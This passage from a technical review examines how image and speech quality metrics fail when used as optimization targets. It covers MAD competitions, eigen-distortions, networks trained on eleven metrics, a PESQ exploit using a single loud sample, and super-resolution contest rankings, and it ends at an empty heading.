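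A proper test used 200 pairs of pictures, made from 10 photographs at 10 noise levels. Five viewers, one of them an author, saw each pair twice beside the original and picked the better picture. At low noise levels they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they found it much easier to choose between pictures with equal MSE than between pictures with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgments better. At high levels the viewers also disagreed with each other about the equal-SSIM pairs. The experiment clearly shows MSE's failures, but with so few viewers it gives only a rough idea of how large SSIM's advantage is.

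A pair that viewers can easily tell apart counts against the fixed metric, however the program found it. But if the pair looks equal, that is only weak evidence for the metric, since the search may have stopped at a local optimum, a picture that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Wang and Simoncelli therefore describe the method as a complement to ordinary validation. They also note that the synthesized pictures may be highly unnatural, in which case a metric's designers could reply that it was never meant for such pictures.

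### Searching among photographs

Restricting the search to realistic pictures avoids that reply. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that selects pictures from a large collection and compares many metrics at once. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works for metrics that aren't differentiable.

The full study, *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020), used 4,744 photographs and 94,880 copies distorted by noise, blur or one of two kinds of compression. The researchers sorted the collection into six quality levels by one metric's scores. Within each level, they picked the two pictures that a second metric scored furthest apart. Repeating this for every ordered pair of 16 metrics gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs of pictures, which 31 people compared.

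In one pair, both pictures scored 30 out of 100 on SSIM, but one scored 78 on MS-SSIM and the other 13. Their quality differed drastically, as MS-SSIM predicted. When the researchers instead searched for pictures that scored 30 on MS-SSIM but differed on SSIM, they found two that scored 53 and 13 on SSIM but looked about equally good. MS-SSIM came first overall. Most of the metrics that relied on machine learning did poorly, despite excellent results on the older, smaller collections. Ma and colleagues suspect that these metrics were trained on too few pictures to represent real photographs.

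PSNR ranked above SSIM here, although it is only a rescaling of MSE, which did worse than SSIM in 2008. A metric's performance depends on which pictures the optimizer can reach, and the two searches covered different ones. Wang and Simoncelli's program could produce any pattern of pixels, including patterns on which MSE does very badly, while Ma and colleagues' could choose only among four familiar kinds of damage. The 2020 rankings also reflect comparisons with 15 other metrics.

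The size of the collection matters too, because a small one doesn't contain enough bad cases for a search to find. Ma and colleagues repeated the competition on CSIQ, a collection with only 866 distorted pictures, all with existing human ratings. Ranking the 16 metrics by how well they exposed other metrics' mistakes gave almost the same order as ranking them by ordinary prediction error (a correlation of 0.95), and so did ranking them by how well they resisted exposure (0.94). But these two CSIQ rankings matched those from the large collection less well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.73.

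### Recovering a known original

Both of these methods ask viewers to choose between two imperfect pictures. In their comparison study, Ding and colleagues set a task with a known right answer. They took an original photograph x and a damaged starting picture, and adjusted the pixels to find

$$y^*=\arg\min_y D(x,y)$$

for each of 17 full-reference metrics D. The original gets a perfect score, so a good metric should lead the search back to it. They ran the test once from pure random noise and once from a JPEG copy of the photograph.

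All 17 metrics' scores improved substantially. Optimizing for MS-SSIM, DISTS, PAMSE (a variant of mean squared error) or NLPD (which imitates early stages of human vision) led back to the original picture. Many of the other metrics produced a picture that looked worse than the starting one despite the better score, often with artifacts characteristic of the metric.

A failed search may have reached a damaged picture that a many-to-one metric scores as perfect, or it may be stuck at a local optimum. Ding and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the information these metrics discard. One network they tested, GTI-CNN, was designed to be insensitive to small geometric changes, but its internal representation also loses a lot of other detail. Searches with many-to-one metrics recovered more of the scene when they started from the JPEG copy than from noise, because the copy already had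 roughly the right brightness in each area and so supplied information that the metric could not.

Passing this test shows little about a metric, however. Mean squared error passes trivially because its only minimum is the original. The test also can't reveal averaging failure, since the program always has the original and never has to estimate it. Ding and colleagues used the test to screen metrics before the trials in which they trained networks.

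### Changes that a learned representation ignores

The same kind of search can examine the features inside a neural network, on which metrics such as LPIPS depend. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, asked which small change to a photograph a model responds to most, and which change of the same size it responds to least. If f is the model's list of responses and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels, a small change ε alters the responses by

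$$\lVert f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\rVert^2\approx\epsilon^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\epsilon$$

The changes that the model predicts will be most and least noticeable are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the model predicts that people will need ten times as much of the second change as of the first to notice it. Berardino and colleagues measured viewers' thresholds, meaning how much of each change they needed before they noticed it. If a model is good, viewers' thresholds for its two changes should be very different.

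They trained several models to predict the human ratings in TID2008, the predecessor of TID2013. A general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 on pictures held back from training. A weighted combination of layers from VGG16, an object-recognition network, reached 0.84, and a model of early vision with only 12 parameters reached 0.82. By this usual measure, the three models are nearly equal.

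When 19 people viewed the extreme changes for six photographs, the order reversed, and the 12-parameter model predicted their sensitivity substantially better than either network. Both networks did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16 alone, which weren't trained on quality ratings. Adding human ratings had raised the correlation without making the model's sensitivities more human. The weighted VGG16 model resembles LPIPS in design, so metrics of that kind may have the same weakness, although Berardino and colleagues didn't test LPIPS itself.

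*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to find the two image changes on which a group of models disagrees most. The optimized changes separated four models of early vision that random changes barely distinguished. For two of these models, when the changes were adjusted until the model rated them equally noticeable, one was obvious to the eye and the other invisible. This comparison relies on visual inspection rather than measured thresholds, but it agrees with the 2017 results.

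Eigen-distortions describe only small changes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for large ones in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's responses at a chosen stage nearly matched its responses to a real photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the colour-science term for physically different stimuli that look identical to people. They made metamers for ten object-recognition networks and asked people to sort the images into 16 categories.

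People recognized fewer and fewer of the metamers as the matched stage moved deeper into the network. For the last stages, people's accuracy was close to chance, about 6%, and many of these metamers looked like noise. The networks recognized the metamers as well as they recognized the photographs. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but never as easy as natural pictures.

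These pictures show what a many-to-one representation discards. The networks were recognition models, though. A quality metric that used only a late layer could give a perfect score to something resembling static, but one that also compares early layers, as LPIPS does, keeps much more of the picture. When people failed to recognize a metamer, other networks generally failed too. This is encouraging for using a held-out judge (a scorer not used in the optimization), because much of what one network discards is peculiar to that network.

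### Metrics without an original

No-reference metrics have also failed in the opposite direction, by responding to changes that people can't see. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested four such metrics, ranging from a hand-designed one to deep networks. For each metric, the study found altered photographs that viewers could not reliably distinguish from the unaltered versions but that received very different scores. Having viewers check each pair matters because a numerical limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee that the changes are invisible.

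An invisible change does no harm to the picture, but it makes the score useless for comparing two systems if either has been optimized for it. When the researchers maximized the score with no other constraint, all four metrics gave higher scores to pictures with visible, annoying distortions.

Pictures that misled one of the four metrics did not mislead the others, which is another reason to check results with a different metric. But in *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (2025), Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues deliberately looked for changes that would mislead other metrics too, and changes developed on image metrics also misled three video metrics. A second metric offers less protection when it relies on similar features.

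Some metrics resist manipulation better than others. *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2022) tested whether adding one fixed pattern to every frame of a video could raise a metric's score. The pattern raised the scores of four of the seven metrics, even after compression, while the other three were stable. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 metrics under several kinds of manipulation and also found some that were highly resistant. A metric that resists a fixed pattern may still fail against a search tailored to each picture, so the three stable metrics in the 2022 study are not necessarily safe to optimize.

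### From one picture to a training run

These searches prove that misjudged pictures exist and show what they look like, but they don't prove that an ordinary training run would produce them. A search can set each of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 colour photograph to suit that photograph, while a network has to use the same parameters for all its pictures. If exploiting an error takes a different, finely tuned pattern for each photograph, the network may never learn to do it.

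Errors that one simple operation can exploit are more worrying. The fixed patterns that Shumitskaya and colleagues found are an example, since a network could easily learn to add the same pattern to everything it outputs. Training experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

A later study shows how much the range of reachable pictures matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, tried to improve flawed photographs by minimizing

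$$D_0(x,x_{\text{init}})-\lambda\,q(x)$$

where D₀ measures how far the result has moved from the starting photograph, q is a no-reference score and λ is the weight on that score. When they searched over pixels with LIQE, a leading no-reference metric, even the best choice of λ failed to improve the photograph. As λ rose, artifacts became more and more pronounced.

They then searched inside a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. The program adjusted the noise (the model's latent representation), so the search could only produce pictures the generator could make. Optimizing for the same metric now improved the photographs. Removing the distance term, which amounts to an infinite λ, still gave better-looking detail, but the overall colours drifted away from the original's. The generator prevented the texture damage seen in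 the pixel search, but a separate constraint was still needed to keep the picture faithful to the scene.

Zhang and colleagues used this setup to compare eight no-reference metrics as optimization targets, keeping everything else the same. Twenty-five people each made 560 choices between pictures optimized for different metrics. The correlations below come from a separate collection of smartphone photographs that none of the metrics had been trained on.

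| Metric | Rank correlation with human ratings | Place by correlation | Place as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | 2 | 6 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 3 | 2 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 4 | 3 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | 5 | 7 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 6 | 5 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 7 | 4 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | 8 | 8 |

The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.62. Ordinary validation identified the best and worst targets but did not reliably rank those in between. CLIPIQA+ fell four places, partly because optimizing for it barely changed the photographs. This does little for a blurry snapshot but avoids spoiling a good one, which optimizing for NIQE tended to do. Optimizing for MUSIQ, which came second, produced unnaturally thick hairs along the edge of an animal's tail.

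The researchers combined features of the three best targets into a new metric. Pictures optimized for it won between 76% and 83% of votes against pictures optimized for its predecessors. When the researchers used it to reprocess the output of existing enhancement programs, viewers preferred the new versions in 77% to 88% of trials. These percentages probably overstate the benefit on a typical photograph, because the researchers had selected photographs on which the competing results differed most. The results also depend on the generator. When it did not take the input photograph as a guide, the search tended to produce over-smoothed, cartoon-like pictures.

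## Training networks on different metrics and asking people which results look best

Researchers train copies of one network on the same task, each to optimize a different metric, and then ask people which copy's pictures look best.

### Eleven metrics and four tasks

In their comparison study, Ding and colleagues trained 44 networks, one for each combination of eleven metrics and four tasks, and asked people which results looked best. They kept ten of the metrics they had screened with the recovery test and added mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the pixel errors without squaring them. The tasks were removing heavy random noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging pictures to four times their width and height, and compressing pictures to at most 0.25 bits per pixel, about a hundredth of their uncompressed size.

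All the networks for a task had the same design and trained on absolute error before switching to their assigned metric. Because of this shared start, if viewers prefer the network that stayed with absolute error, switching to the other metric made the results look worse.

A poor result could also mean that the training had failed. To check for this, Ding and colleagues scored every network's output with all eleven metrics. If training worked, the network trained on a metric should have the best average score on that metric, and this happened in 43 of the 44 cases. The exception was in deblurring, where the network trained on absolute error came second on that metric to the one trained on NLPD, and the two networks' pictures looked similar. The check also shows that a network's score on its own training metric proves little, because a team that trained on any one of the eleven metrics and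 reported only that metric would almost always have beaten the other ten.

The viewers were 25 people aged 18 to 22 who knew something about image processing but not the purpose of the study. They saw the original photograph between two networks' versions of it and chose the better version. They had unlimited time and could zoom in. The 20 photographs, 55 pairs of metrics and 4 tasks gave 4,400 pairs of pictures, and at least five people judged each pair. Ding and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. A lead of 1 point means about 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring picture.

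Among the metrics in the results, VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and CW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts. FSIM and VSI, like GMSD, rely heavily on how steeply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. MAD ("most apparent distortion") is unrelated to the MAD competition between metrics.

| Metric used for training | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
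|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Absolute error | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MAD | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| NLPD | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
| FSIM | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| VIF | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| VSI | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
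| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

DISTS and LPIPS led in three of the four tasks. DISTS's lead over absolute error corresponds to winning about 95% of comparisons in deblurring and about 75% in compression. The difference between DISTS and LPIPS was statistically significant only in super-resolution. Ding and colleagues had designed DISTS, but LPIPS came from another team and did nearly as well, so the advantage of comparing neural-network features doesn't depend on using their own metric.

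In denoising, MS-SSIM and absolute error ranked highest, although seven metrics finished within 0.34 points of each other. Ding and colleagues suggest that a denoising network mainly has to distinguish noise from detail, whereas blurring, shrinking and compression destroy detail that the network has to reinvent, and DISTS and LPIPS reward plausible texture. In denoising, the networks trained on these two metrics sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it could pass for texture.

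MS-SSIM matches the ratings in the older test collections far better than absolute error does, but its advantage as a training target was not significant in any task. Its largest lead, 0.18 points in super-resolution, corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. In denoising, nine of the ten other metrics did worse than absolute error, with MS-SSIM the only exception, and six or seven did worse in each of the other tasks. Switching to these metrics raised their scores but made the pictures look worse than further training on absolute error would have.

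### Familiar pictures and optimized pictures

Ding and colleagues also correlated each metric's ranking of the eleven networks with the viewers' ranking. The table shows these correlations alongside each metric's correlations with human ratings on LIVE and TID2013, using the colour versions of the metrics from the training runs.

| Metric | LIVE | TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
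|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIM | 0.965 | 0.851 | 0.236 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.127 |
| VIF | 0.957 | 0.654 | 0.273 | 0.600 | 0.418 | 0.018 |
| VSI | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.830 | 0.346 | 0.891 | 0.782 | 0.855 |
| MAD | 0.951 | 0.740 | 0.418 | 0.455 | 0.346 | 0.382 |
| GMSD | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.564 | 0.127 | 0.455 | 0.346 |
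| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| NLPD | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.491 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.309 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.091 | 0.018 |

VSI has the highest correlation on TID2013 but almost none on the optimized pictures. LPIPS, which is second to last on TID2013, is one of only two metrics that stay useful. Anyone choosing a training target by TID2013 correlation would have picked VSI and got some of the worst pictures in the study.

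The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable. The older ones cover hundreds or thousands of pictures, while the new ones cover only eleven networks, and with eleven items a correlation below about 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The design also penalizes a metric twice for the same fault, because almost every metric ranks its own network first. If a metric agreed with the viewers about the order of the other ten networks but put its own first when the viewers put it last, its own network would be 10 places out and each of the others 1 place out. The squared differences would add up to 110, and the correlation would be only 0.5.

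The correlations come from ranking only eleven items, so agreement with people on individual pairs of pictures is a useful second check. GMSD did worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. It scored 0.417 in denoising, 0.454 in deblurring and 0.469 in super-resolution. LPIPS scored 0.788 in deblurring and 0.834 in compression. The gradient metrics' failure is therefore real, though the near-zero correlations aren't precise to two decimal places.

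### Artifacts and the design faults behind them

Many of the metrics left a characteristic kind of damage, and Ding and colleagues looked for its cause in each metric's formula.

Networks trained on FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing, or ripples alongside edges. These metrics depend on the strength of the brightness gradient and give little or no weight to other properties, such as the brightness itself. For example, if the gradient is simply the difference between neighbouring pixels, a smooth ramp of 10, 20, 30, 40 and a ripple of 10, 20, 10, 20 have the same gradient strength at every step. This blind spot lets a network add any pattern that has roughly the right gradient strength.

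Networks trained on MAD left white dots in their pictures. MAD summarizes a picture using simple statistics of its response to filters of different sizes and orientations. These statistics don't capture how the parts of a real structure depend on each other, so a picture with dots can match them well enough to get a good score.

VIF exaggerated contrast. Its formula divides a measure of how the two pictures vary together by the variance of the original alone, whereas SSIM also uses the variance of the processed picture. Suppose that processing multiplies the contrast of a window by k and changes nothing else. Leaving out SSIM's small constants, the two ratios become

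$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}=\frac{2k}{1+k^2},\qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2}=k$$

SSIM's ratio is highest at k = 1 and falls to 0.8 when the contrast doubles. The other ratio, which VIF uses inside a longer formula, keeps rising as contrast increases. VIF can therefore rate an enhanced picture above its original, which is sometimes correct, but it also rewards contrast too much. Ding and colleagues suggest including the processed picture's variance in the denominator.

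Colour and brightness shifts had two causes. GMSD discards local brightness, and the denoising network trained on it produced rather dark pictures. MS-SSIM and NLPD were originally designed for greyscale pictures, and applying them separately to the red, green and blue channels ignores hue and saturation. The compression network trained on NLPD turned one photograph reddish. Blur, the most common defect, came mainly from training on absolute error, NLPD and MS-SSIM, and is an example of averaging failure.

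Ding and colleagues based these diagnoses on inspecting the pictures and the formulas. They didn't correct a metric and retrain the network to see whether the artifact went away, and they note that different starting points or network designs could produce different artifacts. However, *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance* (2023) reports some of the same defects in a learned image codec, where training on NLPD and GMSD again led to colour shifts and low contrast. The best metric to train on also depended on the picture. DISTS preserved the important details of a portrait, while MS-SSIM gave unnatural skin colours. On a photograph of a domed building, MS-SSIM was sharper, while DISTS and LPIPS left ringing.

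A holographic display forms a picture by shining laser light on a computed pattern, and a program can adjust that pattern to improve a metric's score. In *Perceptually motivated loss functions for computer generated holographic displays*, Yang, Kadis and colleagues (2022) tried 12 metrics this way and collected 13,200 judgments from 20 people. Optimizing for VIF or FSIM again exaggerated structure, while optimizing for LPIPS or DISTS added spurious texture. Viewers liked the MS-SSIM results best, so the success of the neural-network metrics in three of Ding and colleagues' tasks doesn't extend to every kind of image formation.

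### Preprocessors that raise LPIPS and DISTS

Ding and colleagues compared each network only with networks trained on other metrics, so their ranking doesn't show whether optimizing for even the best of the eleven metrics is better than leaving the picture alone. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, tested this for JPEG compression. They trained a small, 32,707-parameter network to alter a photograph just before compression so that the compressed result would score better against the unaltered original. Ordinary JPEG is not differentiable, so they used a differentiable imitation of it during training.

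The preprocessing improved LPIPS by up to 36.8%, DISTS by up to 34.5% and VIF by up to 98.0%. With standard JPEG software at a low quality setting, the average gains were 18.9% for LPIPS, 6.3% for DISTS and 20.4% for VIF. The researchers then asked 531 people to choose between compressed pictures with and without the preprocessing.

| Metric that the preprocessor targets | Pairs in which the metric favours the processed picture | Choices in which people favour it |
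|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

The test used only a few pairs of pictures, so the exact percentages may not apply to photographs in general. Still, the two metrics that had worked best as training targets now gave better scores to changes that most viewers disliked. One likely reason is that the JPEG format was fixed, which left the preprocessor little room to make real improvements. In Ding and colleagues' compression task, the network controlled both the encoder and the decoder, so it could improve its LPIPS score by reconstructing texture better. For the preprocessor, exploiting the metric's errors may have been the easiest way to improve its score.

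PSNR and SSIM exposed the manipulation best. DISTS did not expose the preprocessor trained on LPIPS, which Siniukov and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two metrics. A held-out metric is therefore more useful when it works differently from the one used in training, even if it predicts human ratings less accurately.

### A good judge can be a poor target

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, tested whether more accurate metrics make better training targets. They built six metrics that use the DISTS formula with different neural networks, measured how well each metric predicted human ratings on four datasets, and then used each one to train the same super-resolution network.

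One of the six metrics used a network with random weights. It predicted ratings worst on all four collections, but training with it gave an average quality score of 58.0. A metric based on ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, gave 54.4, and one based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave 42.0. The CLIP metric therefore led to worse pictures than training on absolute error alone, which doesn't model perception and gave 52.0.

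These quality scores came from four no-reference metrics, which weakens the result. One of them, LIQE, is built on CLIP and may well share some of the CLIP metric's errors. When the researchers combined each training metric with absolute error, LIQE rated the CLIP-trained network's pictures highest of the six, while the other three no-reference metrics put them last or next to last.

Networks trained on metrics that compare deep features, such as LPIPS, can also produce images covered in a checkerboard pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute such artifacts to information that the feature comparison discards, or to the complexity of the underlying networks. Checkerboards appeared with their own metrics too, even though these are injective, like DISTS, meaning that different images always produce different features.

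Restoration researchers commonly deal with these patterns by adding an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the first network's output from real photographs, and the first network is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its output as real. When Zhang and colleagues added this loss, the checkerboards mostly disappeared. The five metrics with trained weights now gave almost the same average quality, between 61.6 and 62.1, while the random-weight metric fell to 55.7. The adversarial loss seems to work well only when combined with a reasonably accurate metric, but among such metrics the choice mattered little in this experiment.

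The scores may exaggerate the benefit of an adversarial loss, which sharpens texture. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* that plain sharpening can raise learned no-reference scores even when the result looks unnatural. They also found that LPIPS gives better scores to super-resolution networks trained with discriminators than to newer diffusion-based ones whose faces, fur and buildings look more realistic. LPIPS was one of the two best metrics for judging the networks that Ding and colleagues trained, but it may not be as accurate on later methods.

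Discriminators make poor general-purpose judges. In Ding and colleagues' test, a discriminator's output correlated at only 0.366 with human ratings on LIVE. Zhang and colleagues found that features from trained discriminators were little or no better than random ones as the starting point for a new quality metric. A discriminator only has to learn what currently distinguishes one network's output from real images. That knowledge is too narrow for rating pictures in general, but it probably helps during training, because the discriminator can learn to detect each new artifact.

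No-reference metrics have caused similar problems when used as training targets. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues chose MUSIQ because it agreed with human choices between super-resolved pictures 82.7% of the time on a large test set. But fine-tuning a network directly on MUSIQ produced regular, structured artifacts. These disappeared when the researchers allowed only low-rank updates, which confine training to a small set of coordinated changes to the network's weights. Viewers preferred the resulting pictures to those from an earlier method that relied on human rankings. In *OARS* (2026), reinforcement learning on predicted quality alone raised a super-resolution model's MUSIQ score from 68.6 to 71.8, but the pictures had severe artifacts and matched the originals less well on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. *FinPercep-RM*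 (2025) attributes such problems to metrics that give only one score for the whole picture, which can miss small local defects.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *HoOPOE* that a metric could fail at one optimization task and succeed at another. They optimized holograms using CVVDP, a detailed model of which differences people can see in colour video. CVVDP rated the resulting picture more than 1 point above a visibly better one, on a scale where 1 point means that 75% of viewers should prefer the higher-scoring picture. The metric was systematically misjudging the pictures that the search produced. Searches from different starting points reached similarly good scores, so the search wasn't just getting stuck.

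Chen and colleagues then used CVVDP only to choose the 12 weights of a simpler loss, a weighted squared error over four levels of detail and three colour channels. They optimized the hologram's millions of pixels against this simple loss rather than against CVVDP. They also added three weights for changes over time, which people chose. Twelve viewers then compared the results with those of other losses and preferred the new loss over the next best 68% of the time. Adding more realistic models of vision to the loss, such as the way busy texture hides errors, made the holograms worse, which suggests that a more faithful model of human vision can be harder to optimize safely than a crude one.

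### A speech network trained on PESQ

The clearest case of a network exploiting its metric's flaws comes from audio. PESQ, a full-reference metric for speech, compares a processed recording with a clean one to predict the mean opinion score listeners would give. Researchers have long used it to rank networks that remove background noise. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained one network to maximize PESQ, using a differentiable approximation, and another of the same design to minimize mean squared error.

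| Recording | PESQ | POLQA, the successor to PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unprocessed | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have been state of the art on this benchmark. Ten audio experts rated 10 recordings in each version without knowing which version they were hearing. They rated the PESQ-trained network's output worst, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve, probably because of the high-pitched artifacts it had added. The listening test was small, but the output also scored below the noisy recordings on most of the automatic metrics that the researchers hadn't trained on.

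To look for other weaknesses, de Oliveira and colleagues trained another network to raise PESQ while making the waveform as different as possible from the clean one. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers then took the unprocessed noisy recordings and changed only the first sample, a single number, to 666. This raised the average PESQ to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the benchmark's public leaderboard in June 2024.

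The trick works because PESQ first adjusts the two recordings to the same loudness, which it estimates by summing the squared samples. One enormous sample dominates that sum, so PESQ gets the level of the rest of the recording wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. It doesn't penalize the click itself because its next step multiplies the first sample by zero. The researchers removed this weakness from their approximation of PESQ by basing the loudness estimate on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, and the repaired version still had a correlation of 0.973 with real PESQ scores. But the network with the high-pitched artifacts had never used the click, so this repair would not have prevented those artifacts.

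## How viewers rate codecs and super-resolution systems tuned for fidelity

The training experiments kept the network fixed and changed only the metric. Viewing panels and contests usually compare whole systems that differ in design, training data and objective, so they can show which pictures people prefer but rarely which part of a system's objective is responsible.

### Encoders that give up PSNR to keep grain

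Suppose a patch of sky in a film has random grain with a standard deviation of 5 levels, and the encoder doesn't have enough bits to store it exactly. If the encoder replaces the grain with a flat patch, the mean squared error is 25, which gives a PSNR of 34.2 dB. If it substitutes new random grain of the same strength, the error rises to 50 and the PSNR falls to 31.1 dB, because the old and new grain don't line up. A viewer would hardly notice the substitution but might well notice if the grain were missing. An encoder tuned for PSNR therefore shows the same averaging failure, smoothing away grain and fine texture.

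The open-source video encoder x264 has an option to counter this, called psychovisual rate-distortion optimization or psy-RD. An encoder normally chooses, for each block of the picture, the version with the lowest combined cost in error and bits. Psy-RD adds a penalty for having more or less detail than the original. In simplified form, the cost is

$$J=D+\psi\,\lvert E(x)-E(y)\rvert+\lambda R$$

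where D is the squared error, E is the amount of detail in a block, R is the number of bits, and ψ and λ are weights. If E is the variance, the flat patch of sky costs 25 + 25ψ and the patch with new grain costs 50, leaving aside the bits. The encoder will keep some grain once ψ exceeds 1.

x264 applies psy-RD by default, and its special settings for a high PSNR or SSIM turn it off, so its developers accepted lower scores on purpose. In *Encoding challenge*, a forum thread about a compression contest, one user wanted the organizers to ban those settings because they trade visual quality for SSIM points. Grozdan (2009), in *on psy_rd*, likewise advised another user not to put much trust in PSNR and SSIM when using psychovisual options. These are the opinions of experienced users, not results from a panel. *Perceptual Evaluation of Psychovisual Rate-Distortion Enhancement in Video Coding* (2017)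 noted that little research had tested whether the option improves perceived quality, despite its popularity.

SVT-AV1-PSY (2025), a project that maintains a modified version of the SVT-AV1 encoder, argued in a set of slides that encoder development had shifted its focus from perceptual quality to metrics since x264. According to the slides, SVT-AV1 targets the average of PSNR, SSIM and VMAF. The account is partisan because the project was promoting its own alternative, but it explains why the developers thought a separate version was worthwhile.

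### Super-resolution contests

The best-known panel result in super-resolution dates from 2017. Ledig, Theis and colleagues, in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a network called SRResNet on squared error. They then trained the same design, under the name SRGAN, on a comparison of neural-network features plus an adversarial loss. Twenty-six people rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). These are the scores on a standard set of 100 photographs enlarged four times in each direction:

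| Version | PSNR (dB) | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation, which uses no network | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | – | 4.46 |

Viewers rated SRGAN far above the network with the best PSNR, even though SRGAN's PSNR was lower than that of simple interpolation. SRGAN's objective introduced both a feature comparison and an adversarial loss, so we can't tell from these scores how much each affected the ratings.

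The organizers of the PIRM 2018 super-resolution contest, who included Blau and Michaeli, designed the rules around the tradeoff between distortion and realism. They divided the entries into three bands by root-mean-square error and ranked the entries within each band by an automatic index of realism. A team could not win with realistic pictures that differed too much from the originals.

The current NTIRE contest instead ranks teams separately by PSNR and by a perceptual score. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 31 teams. The perceptual score is the sum of six automatic metrics (LPIPS, DISTS, CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, MUSIQ and NIQE), each rescaled so that its best possible value is about 1. A team from Samsung won both rankings, but the teams that came second to ninth on the perceptual score took the last eight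 places on PSNR, which shows a clear tradeoff between the two.

Neither ranking involved viewers, and the leading teams trained directly on the metrics used to score them. Samsung's team added all six metrics to its training loss, and the runner-up used five. Honor's team, which came third, added a loss to raise its CLIP-IQA score. It reported that this loss could introduce false textures and other artifacts, and that pictures looked more natural without it. Another team ranked fourth on PSNR but 23rd on the perceptual score. It attributed its poor placing partly to its decision not to train on the metrics.

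The winning perceptual score was 4.35 in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (x4)* (2025) and 4.79 a year later. The rise could reflect better pictures, closer fitting to the six metrics, or both. The 2026 results include no held-out judge that could distinguish these explanations, and Honor's experience is a reason to be suspicious of the rise.

Contests can use viewer ratings instead of metrics. In Microsoft's *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing* (2025), people watched the source clip and the processed clip in random order and rated the difference from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), so they could rate a processed clip above its source.

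### Codecs trained for realism

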